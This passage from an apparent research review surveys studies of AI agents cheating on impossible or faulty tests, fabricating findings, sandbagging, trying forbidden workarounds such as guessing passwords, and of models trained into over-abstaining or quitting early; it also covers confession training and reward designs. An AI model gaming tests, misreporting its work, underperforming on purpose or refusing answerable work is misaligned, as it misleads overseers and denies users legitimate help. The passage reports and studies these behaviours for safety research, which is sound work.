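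Rejecting the cheats afterwards gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record gives agents both a working method and a sign of what the system permits, and recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Models differ here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Some other models cheat too readily for peers to make a difference. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that 86.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed a contradictory test on their first try, before another agent had sent them any message. The experiment found no clear evidence that its agents influenced one another, but few of them posted messages, so it could easily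 have missed an effect.

### Data with nothing to find

Faulty tests are a narrow kind of impossibility, since an agent can often spot the fault by reading the test. In research, an agent has to analyze the data to find that an effect is absent. In one such task, from *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents received a table of random numbers with labels decided by coin flips and had to write a program that predicted the labels. No program can do better than 50% on new data, so the honest conclusion is that the data contain no signal.

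The instructions did little to encourage that conclusion. Under them, agents had to get the best possible score on a public test set and keep experimenting until someone interrupted them, thinking harder if they ran out of ideas. Keeping the best of many attempts inflates the result, especially on small datasets, as with the AI scientists that could see their test scores. In the smallest version of the task, which has 20 public test examples, if twenty independent programs guess at random, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets 14 or more right.

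Two language models judged whether each submitted program relied on an illegitimate gain. On average, they flagged 16.3% of the runs where the data contained no signal. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on two other tasks, where the data contained both a real signal and a shortcut that raised the public score but would fail on new data.

The judges assessed the submitted program, so a run could pass whether or not the agent's summary said that there was no signal. The lower figure therefore does not mean that 84% of agents reported an honest null. Agents often broke the rules by using the public test labels to choose between programs, but the judges did not count this if the final program scored near chance on hidden data. The judges also disagreed most on this task, with one finding illegitimate gains in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

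In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that a higher score did not count as a success if it came from a shortcut, and asked agents to report suspected shortcuts. Across the three tasks, this lowered the rate of illegitimate gains only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while most of the other models' rates changed little. Asking agents to judge the validity of every experiment as they logged it did not help either.

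Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of illegitimate gains, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had made little effort or the company serving the model had returned empty responses, but in either case, a benchmark that counts only cheating makes an agent that does nothing look honest.

### A separate reward for admitting failure

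All of these experiments tested models after training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a change to training itself. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The process has four steps:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
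3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. It considers whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
4. The training program applies that score only to the confession. The score for the main answer stays the same whatever the model admits.

A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it broke instructions in a third of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 13% of the violations. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not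 noticed its mistake.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a model able to fool both graders would usually find it easier to earn the second reward by telling the truth. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while cheating fools the grader 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward on average for the main answer. Denying it in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but a model that admits cheating can point to the evidence. Honesty earns more reward for the confession as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

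An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to deceive the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. It eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective rather than that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

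Confessions could make null results much easier to interpret. An agent that stopped after three of forty files would have a reason to say so, and a reader could then tell its report from an honest null. But the separate reward for confessing gives the agent no reason to read the other 37. Suppose an honest confession earns an extra reward K in the incentive model. An agent that works, one that quits early and one that invents a discovery can all earn K by admitting what they did, so K cancels out of every comparison between them. The developer still has to make searching worth the effort and ensure that agents don't gain by fabricating.

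If the developer used confessions as evidence and took the reward away from agents that admit inventing a discovery, agents would have a reason to stop admitting it. An agent whose fabrication would otherwise have gone undetected would lose R1 + F by admitting it, so K would have to be larger than R1 + F. The developer can safely use confessions to decide which reports to trust or investigate, provided that the outcome does not feed back into the model's reward.

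Confessions also depend on the agent knowing that it fell short. An agent told to read every file can check whether it did, but one told to search thoroughly may wrongly believe that it did enough.

Confession training could also affect how well the model does its main task, because it changes the parameters the model uses for that task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that is inactive while the model works on its main answer.

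### Solvable tasks where giving up is wrong

An agent that declared every task impossible would have had a perfect record on Ozer and Nti's tasks, all of which contained a contradictory test. The Claude models did better by identifying the faulty test, but a cheating rate alone cannot show the difference. Zhong and colleagues also ran the original, solvable versions of their tasks. They say that allowing agents to flag a task as impossible caused a relatively small loss in performance, but they do not report how often agents wrongly gave up.

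The balance between solvable and impossible tasks would matter even more in training. Suppose that a developer pays 1 for solving a solvable task, 1 for correctly flagging an impossible one, and nothing otherwise. A share π of the tasks are solvable, and an agent that does the work solves a share d of those and correctly flags a share h of the impossible ones. An agent that flags everything without looking earns 1 − π. Working pays at least as well when

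πd − (1 − π)(1 − h) ≥ c.

If half of the tasks are solvable, with d at 0.6 and h at 0.9, the left side is 0.25, so working is worthwhile as long as the effort it takes counts for no more than 0.25. If only one task in ten is solvable, with the same d and h, the left side is −0.03, and flagging everything earns more even when work takes no effort. The solvable tasks must also be ones the agent can sometimes solve. If the agent fails or gives up in every attempt in a rollout group on a solvable task, the group gives GRPO no training signal.

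Developers also can't easily be certain that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed a tool that seemed essential to each of its tasks. The best model failed to recognise the problem and carried on in 23.5% of cases. But GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 of the supposedly impossible tasks, and a developer who rewarded only the answer "impossible" would have penalised it for completing them.

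Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured both persisting too long and giving up too early. They added twelve kinds of obstacle to 102 solvable repair tasks. Some, such as files the agent had no permission to edit, required outside help. Others, such as a failed connection, went away if the agent tried again. For each obstacle that did not clear by itself, they specified what an agent had to observe and which remedies it had to try before it had enough evidence to decide what to do.

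Eight models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps. When they needed outside help, they had enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 further tool calls, and 34.0% of runs reached a limit on steps or on replies without a tool call. Giving agents a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, lowered the average number of further calls to 17.5 and the share of runs that reached a limit to 6.7%. It also lowered the share of runs in which agents tried forbidden workarounds, such as guessing passwords, after they had enough evidence, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

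The tool occasionally caused agents to give up too early. In ten runs, agents asked for help and submitted no repair, although the obstacle would have gone away after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate on tasks with temporary obstacles fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Success rates on tasks without obstacles rose for some models and fell for others, by at most 3.9 percentage points.

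Requests for help nearly always described the obstacle clearly, but 35.7% left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. A reader also needs that information to judge a null result.

Chen and colleagues suggest using their records of evidence and attempted remedies to train agents, though they have not done so. A developer could use an effort-conditioned reward, which would reward "I cannot do this" only if the agent had already gathered the required evidence. Someone would first have to specify how much evidence is enough. That is feasible for a locked file, where a few checks are sufficient, but much harder for an open research question.

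## Question-answering models that learn to stay silent

Researchers have also studied the decision to give up in a simpler setting, where a language model answers a factual question from memory or from supplied documents. There is no search to skip, so the cost of work c is zero, and the grader has an answer key. The model may abstain by answering "I don't know". Even in this setting, training with fixed rewards has produced some models that never abstain and others that almost always do.

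### When it pays to answer

Suppose the grader pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. (This λ is a penalty, unrelated to the correction factor in the minimum wage study.) If the model's answer would be correct with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward answers when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

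With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. A penalty of 4.5 raises this threshold to 0.82, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. This scoring rule is a special case of the incentive model, with R1 = 1, R0 = 0, F = λ and a grader that catches every wrong guess.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most training and testing works this way. Graders give nothing for "I don't know", so models learn to guess, and some guesses are hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. The paper proposes telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering raises its expected score only when its chance of being right is above t.

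### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models using GRPO on a reward of this kind, with λ set to 1. It compared this reward with a two-valued one that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

In a rollout group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward gives both attempts −1, so the group has no effect on training. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. In a larger group, an abstention earns more than the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is again the threshold of 0.5.

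The main test used CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. With retrieved documents but no extra training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. Training with the two-valued reward raised correct answers to 60.3%, but the model almost stopped abstaining and still got 39.5% wrong. With the three-valued reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on 24.0%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

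Without retrieved documents, the gain came entirely from abstaining. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its correct answers from 32.1% to 31.0%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The share of abstentions rose with the reward, from 15.4% at −0.5 to 33.7% at +0.5. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 points to 49.2.

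### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same three-valued reward on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions, and got much worse results. The table shows the share of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for two models. The last row for each model shows the results of the method that Gao and colleagues developed in response.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
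|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

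Early in training, most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always gets a positive advantage if its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned to answer better. When the researchers trained on batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained every time. The rewards within each group were then identical, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

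Their remedy is a reward that depends on whether any attempt in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward for correctness instead, which gives the model time to improve its answers.

When the researchers used the plain reward for all questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. It never started again, because the second stage rewarded abstentions and the model no longer produced any.

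KARL keeps more correct answers than the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones. If even one attempt in a group is correct, KARL scores abstaining the same as a mistake, even when the model would usually be wrong. On Wei and colleagues' measure, KARL does better than the three-valued reward for Llama (26.0 points against 23.4) but worse for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

A fixed reward for abstaining can also affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams, with rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. When abstaining earned 0, Granite 3.3 2B abstained on 78% of the questions and Qwen 3 4B on 16%. When it earned 0.3, Granite abstained on all of them and Qwen on 41%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, but these differences are too large to be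 chance.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage rather than the reward. If a share p̂ of the answers in a group is correct, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, which favours abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. It adds this term after dividing by σ because changing the reward itself also weakened the advantage of rare correct answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points.

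TIAR detected unanswerable questions better than the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. The gain is modest and comes from a single training run of 20 steps. TIAR also does not remove the trap, because p̂ is zero in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, so the adjustment pushes the model even harder towards abstaining.

### Why the starting point does not hold the model back

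Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's outputs drift away from those of the model they started with. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that the penalty can fail to stop the trained model from abstaining on everything, even if the original model answered most questions.

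Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(s/(1 − s)), which training adjusts. The original model had log-odds v₀, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Training then changes v in proportion to

s(1 − s) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the average reward for answering, and the last part is the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. The reward gradient and the KL penalty's pull therefore both shrink as the model stops answering.

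The total penalty is also limited. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the penalty for never answering is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. With β at 0.001, that is about 0.002, far less than the penalty of 1 or more that the model avoids for each wrong answer.

If the model could set v separately for every question, this would do little harm. Questions with p above the threshold would still move towards answering. Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, a general collapse needs three conditions:

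1. Answering everything loses reward on average, because the average p is below λ/(1 + λ).
2. The questions share a bounded readout. A few common parameters decide whether to answer, based on a confidence signal with a limited range.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

When all three conditions hold, hard questions push the shared parameters towards abstaining, and the model stops answering easy questions too. Removing any one of the conditions prevents this collapse.

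A simplified case shows how fast this happens. Suppose answering loses D on average and the same v applies to every question. The mean reward is −L, where L = sD. When s is small, training lowers v at a rate of about sD, and s falls in proportion, so L falls at a rate of about L². The solution is

L = 1 / (t + constant),

where t is training time. The mean reward rises towards zero, and each halving of the remaining loss takes twice as long as the one before. For the full model, Che and colleagues prove the same result up to logarithmic factors. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model answered fewer and fewer questions.

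The model can eventually recover by learning to answer only the questions it is likely to get right, but with a bounded readout this may take far longer than a normal training run. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction from the one used in standard training would help, because it grows without limit as the model stops answering.

### How the penalty loses its size

GRPO causes a further problem once answers become rare. When only one attempt in a group answers, the size of the penalty drops out, just as it did for the effort check that caught one attempt in twelve. A wrong answer then counts exactly as much against answering as a correct one counts for it. The average push towards answering is therefore proportional to

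p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A developer who sets λ to 4.5, intending a threshold of 0.82, gets a threshold of 0.5. A question with p = 0.7 loses 0.65 on average when the model answers it, yet training makes an answer more likely.

This shift applies only when the model answers a question less often than about once per group. Above that rate, training pushes it back towards abstaining. For questions with p between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects can balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model answers. Skipping groups with identical rewards, as some versions of GRPO do, does not help. Che and colleagues show that the expected change per attempt stays the same.

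Che and colleagues give three reasons why TruthRL's success may not contradict this theory, though it seems to. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so its intended threshold is already 0.5 and cannot shift. Its training questions may have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering all of them gained reward on average. And if answering everything did lose reward, the theory predicts that mean reward would rise during a collapse, so a rising mean would not be evidence against one.

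The published results fit the explanation about training questions fairly well. With documents, the Llama model that answered nearly everything on CRAG was right 60% of the time. Without training, both models in the KARL experiments gave more wrong answers than correct ones. But Qwen2.5 7B without documents is an exception. Trained with the two-valued reward, it got 64.5% of the CRAG questions wrong, so answering everything lost reward. With the three-valued reward, it still answered about a third of them and got three in four of those right. Perhaps a large model is not always limited to a shared, bounded readout, in which case the theory would not predict a collapse.

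### Experiments at two sizes

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They restricted the first word of each output to a choice between answering and refusing, so they could directly read the probability of answering. The training method subtracts a group average from each reward but does not divide by σ, so these runs test the collapse but not the shifted threshold. To test the shifted threshold, they trained only a four-parameter readout on answers graded in advance. As predicted, once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect.

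In the 1.5B runs, the researchers tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

They then repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving the KL penalty in place. The median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions had stopped the model from answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was almost zero.

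The 7B model was initially less overconfident. When allowed to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer.

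### Always answer and state a confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c, its estimated probability of being right. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer decides about abstention only at deployment, by withholding answers whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Changing λ then requires no retraining.

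The term (Y − c)² is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average from this part of the reward, while reporting 1 earns 0.70. The incentive to move c towards the true probability is proportional to p − c. It no longer includes the factor s(1 − s), because the model always answers, so it remains even when the model is usually wrong.

The Brier score alone would create a new way to quit early. A model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average if it answers and reports its confidence honestly, but it is guaranteed 1 if it deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence. The α term rewards correct answers, and Che and colleagues show that when α is above 1, a better chance of being right always raises the average reward.

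In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour when they trained a 3B Qwen model on four sets of mathematics and reading questions. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets. Weighting correctness and the Brier score equally kept accuracy close to that of a model rewarded only for correctness.

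Doubling the weight on the Brier score hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it almost to zero on another. On reading questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% for easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% for hard ones. With the doubled weight, an honest attempt receives less reward on average than a deliberate failure whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 0.5, so the incentive to give up was strongest on hard questions. Some of the model's outputs were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

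In Che and colleagues' tests with α set to 2, the new reward worked much better than the penalty. The share of questions the 1.5B model would answer at deployment rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% answered and 94% accuracy. In a simulation with λ at 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions, the model trained on confidence answered 44.2%, and the model trained with the penalty answered none.

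These experiments have important limits. Each 7B result comes from a single run, both models belong to one family, and the researchers chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose reward. They did not test refusals in free text. They used a linear function to read the model's confidence from its internal state, instead of asking the model to state it. Tan and colleagues did train models to state their confidence, and with equal weights, the 3B model's stated confidence closely matched how often it was right on a set of mathematics problems.

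Using this method for research would require deciding what counts as an answer. "There is no effect" is a claim that can be wrong, so a model could attach a confidence level to it. "There is not enough evidence to tell" is closer to an abstention. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should report insufficient information with full confidence or offer a guess with confidence near zero. Either way, grading requires knowing the correct answer. The method also covers only honesty about what the model already knows, and whether a scoring rule rewards the effort of finding out more is a separate question.

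### Abstention can still work during training

Removing abstention from training may not be necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow whatever accuracy target t the user sets in the prompt. They started from the penalty t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. In an earlier attempt with GRPO, the model had behaved the same whatever the target. The paper traces this failure to the division by σ, which hid the size of the penalty because most groups contained at most two different rewards.

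Their method, RLEC, leaves out that division. Without it, large penalties can dominate training, such as the penalty of 9 for a target of 0.9. RLEC therefore gradually scales down the rewards for high targets. It multiplies all the rewards for a question by the same number, so the threshold stays the same.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division by σ, the differences between targets almost disappeared.

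The model could abstain throughout training, but it did not end up always abstaining. The choice of targets may have helped. They ranged from 0 to 0.9, and at least a tenth of them were 0. At a target of 0, abstaining never gives a higher reward than answering. For many targets, answering every question would therefore have given a positive reward.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model on correctness plus a Brier score and withholds low-confidence answers afterwards. Their score combined accuracy and willingness to answer by giving each correct answer 1 − t points and each wrong one −t. The 4B model scored higher with RLCR, at 0.235 against 0.214, but missed its accuracy targets by 9.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for RLEC. At 30B, RLEC did better on both measures. Both methods failed on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions,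 where even the 30B models fell short of their accuracy targets by an average of 37 percentage points.

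## Search agents credited for "I don't know" only under conditions

A search agent sends queries to a search engine, reads the passages that come back, and then searches again, answers or abstains. Unlike a model that answers from memory, it can skip searches, so its "I don't know" may be an honest null or a case of early quitting. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) present methods meant to reward honest abstentions without teaching agents to quit early. The methods, Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO) and Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), both train Qwen models on questions that need several facts from Wikipedia, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Both make the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model fails at the question.

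### Agents trained only to be correct

Liu and colleagues first compared Qwen2.5 7B with ReSearch, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with GRPO to search and answer correctly. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. On a test of 80 questions, ReSearch answered 51.25% correctly, compared with 41.25% for Qwen2.5 7B. But it abstained on only 3.65% (about three questions), compared with 18.75% (15 questions) for Qwen2.5 7B, and its share of wrong answers was higher, at about 45% compared with 40%.

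In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found the same effect in a larger test. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on answerable questions, rewarding only correct answers, and tested it on questions whose answers they had deleted from the search index. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

Stronger models seldom abstain either. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that contained the answers to 557 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on 0.4% to 2.3% of the questions. They answered 28% to 42% correctly from memory, so answering was not always a mistake, but 35% to 53% of their responses were wrong or hedged. With a system prompt instructing them to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence, they abstained on 11% to 21%.

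Search-R1, an agent trained only for correctness, never abstained in this test. Even when the search tool reported finding nothing reliable, the agent abstained in fewer than 1% of runs. In 72% of the runs where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning described a finding that the search had not returned.

### Rewarding abstention when the whole group fails

In BAPO, the model attempts each training question eight times, with up to three searches per attempt. An answer receives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matches the reference answer, and badly formatted output receives −1. If none of the eight attempts receives a positive reward for correctness, each abstention receives 0.5; otherwise it receives nothing. KARL uses a similar test for models without a search tool.

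Suppose the agent abstains in two of the eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other six. Training then makes abstaining more likely. If one of those six answers had been right, training would have reinforced only that answer and discouraged the abstentions as much as the wrong answers.

In a preliminary run with this rule alone, the model learned to abstain instead of attempting hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the plain correctness reward. Liu and colleagues therefore added two switches that suspend the reward for abstaining.

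Whether abstentions are rewarded depends partly on the stage of training. At first, they are rewarded only when they make up less than 5% of responses. Once the validation score has stopped improving for several steps, the program turns the reward on fully. It also begins giving the model up to two more rounds of attempts at any question where it has neither answered correctly nor abstained.

The 5% floor preserves some abstentions for the later stage. When the researchers set it to zero, the model stopped abstaining in the first stage and never started again.

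The other switch applies to individual questions in the later stage. If the eight attempts at a question give at least four different answers, abstentions get no reward. Liu and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the model is still exploring.

The table shows results for a 3B model, averaged over four sets of questions. Precision is the share of given answers that were correct.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
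|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 45.1% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |
| BAPO without the question-level switch | 43.3% | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| BAPO without either switch | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |

BAPO made the model abstain on about a sixth of the questions with almost no loss of correct answers. The stage switch seems to matter most. The effect of the question-level switch may be due to chance, because separate training runs can differ by more than 1.5 points. The run with the floor at zero never abstained, so its rewards were almost the same as in plain training, yet it got only 40.7% of the questions right.

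Whether the full BAPO method is the best of these depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It answered 38% of the questions wrongly, compared with 16% for the fixed reward. On Wei and colleagues' measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, the fixed reward scores 14.3 points and full BAPO scores 6.4. Full BAPO scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.64 of the credit for a correct one. Liu and colleagues prefer the full method because their score, which combines precision and accuracy, penalises frequent abstention more heavily.

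Results for larger models were similar. At 7B, BAPO raised average precision from 51.7% to 57.8% and lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 50.5%. At 14B, the largest size tested, precision rose from 56.6% to 65.7% and accuracy fell to 54.0%.

BAPO's question-level switch may also withhold the reward on the questions where the model has the least idea of the answer, because scattered answers can mean that the model is guessing rather than exploring. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning to measure its confidence, and uses that measure to train it to abstain.

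### A fixed reward of 0.05

AWA-RL replaces BAPO's yes-or-no test with a reward that varies with the difficulty of the question. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model that could take up to 20 turns per question and attempted each question 16 times. Some runs started "from scratch" with the standard Qwen model. Others had a "cold start", in which the model first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

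They began with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount in between for abstaining. Training from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led the model to abstain on 99.9% of the test questions. In theory, a model offered that reward should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%.

The cause is probably GRPO's division by σ, which cancels the size of the reward in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, as it cancelled the size of the penalty in Che and colleagues' analysis. If one attempt in 16 abstains and the other 15 are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9. If one of those 15 were right instead, an abstention rewarded with 0.05 would get an advantage of about −0.06. The effect of the small reward therefore depends on how many groups contain a correct answer,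 and there may be few early in training from scratch.

The cold-start model, which answered 53% of the test questions correctly before reinforcement learning, did not collapse. As the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.8, its abstention rate rose from 1.2% to 44.1%, its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 42.6%, and its precision rose from 55.9% to 74.7%.

### Mixing in unanswerable questions

Zhang and colleagues also added unanswerable questions to the training data, counting abstention as correct on those questions. When they trained from scratch without any unanswerable questions, the model abstained on 0.5% of ordinary test questions. That rate rose to 6.0%, 29.3% and 52.2% when unanswerable questions made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. Accuracy rose slightly, from 47.2% to 48.3%, at the 10% share but fell to 30.5% at the 30% share.

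After a cold start, the same mixtures had almost no effect, and the model abstained on at most 1.8% of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues see this as overconfidence. But every test question had an answer, so the model might have learned to abstain only on unanswerable questions. They do not report a test on new unanswerable questions, which would show which explanation is right.

The abstention rate was also hard to control through imitation. When 10% to 30% of the cold-start transcripts ended in abstention, the model abstained on 10.7% to 13.1% of test questions, and it abstained least often at 30%.

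### The courage exponent

For each training question, AWA-RL estimates the chance p that the model will answer correctly. It measures p once, before this training begins, using a version of the model that does not abstain. The basic reward for abstaining is

R = 1 − p^γ.

The exponent γ, which Zhang and colleagues call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering γ raises p^γ and reduces the reward for abstaining. The formula treats any p below 0.05 as 0.05 to keep the model from giving up on hard questions.

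Answering earns an average reward of p, the model's chance of being right, so abstaining earns a higher reward when p is below 1 − p^γ. This happens when p is below 0.5 if γ is 1, and below about 0.245 if γ is 0.2. With γ at 0.2, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.21 by abstaining, so it should answer. With a 20% chance, it would earn 0.28 by abstaining, so it should abstain.

Zhang and colleagues instead describe the balance as a comparison of p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put the threshold at about 3% for γ = 0.2. But the training program rewards correct answers only as often as they occur, so the higher threshold applies.

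The program then corrects this reward according to how often the model abstains across the whole batch. The predicted rate is 1 minus the average of p^γ, and the relative excess is

E = (actual rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate.

If the model abstains too often, the reward becomes

R − (E / E_max)(R + 1),

where E_max is the value of E when every attempt abstains. If the model abstains too rarely, E is negative and the reward becomes

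R − E(1 − R).

The reward can therefore range from −1, when the agent abstains on every attempt, to 1, when it never abstains. The program averages E over recent steps and rounds it to the nearest 0.1 to avoid reacting to random variation.

Suppose the predicted abstention rate is 20% and a question has p = 0.2 and γ = 0.2. When the actual rate matches the prediction, abstaining earns 0.28. If the model abstains 40% of the time, the reward drops to −0.04, less than for a wrong answer. If it abstains only 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.64, so abstaining would be better than answering even on a question it had a 60% chance of getting right. The threshold of 0.245 holds only when the model abstains about as often as predicted, so the correction works much like a quota.

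### Results with AWA-RL

The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

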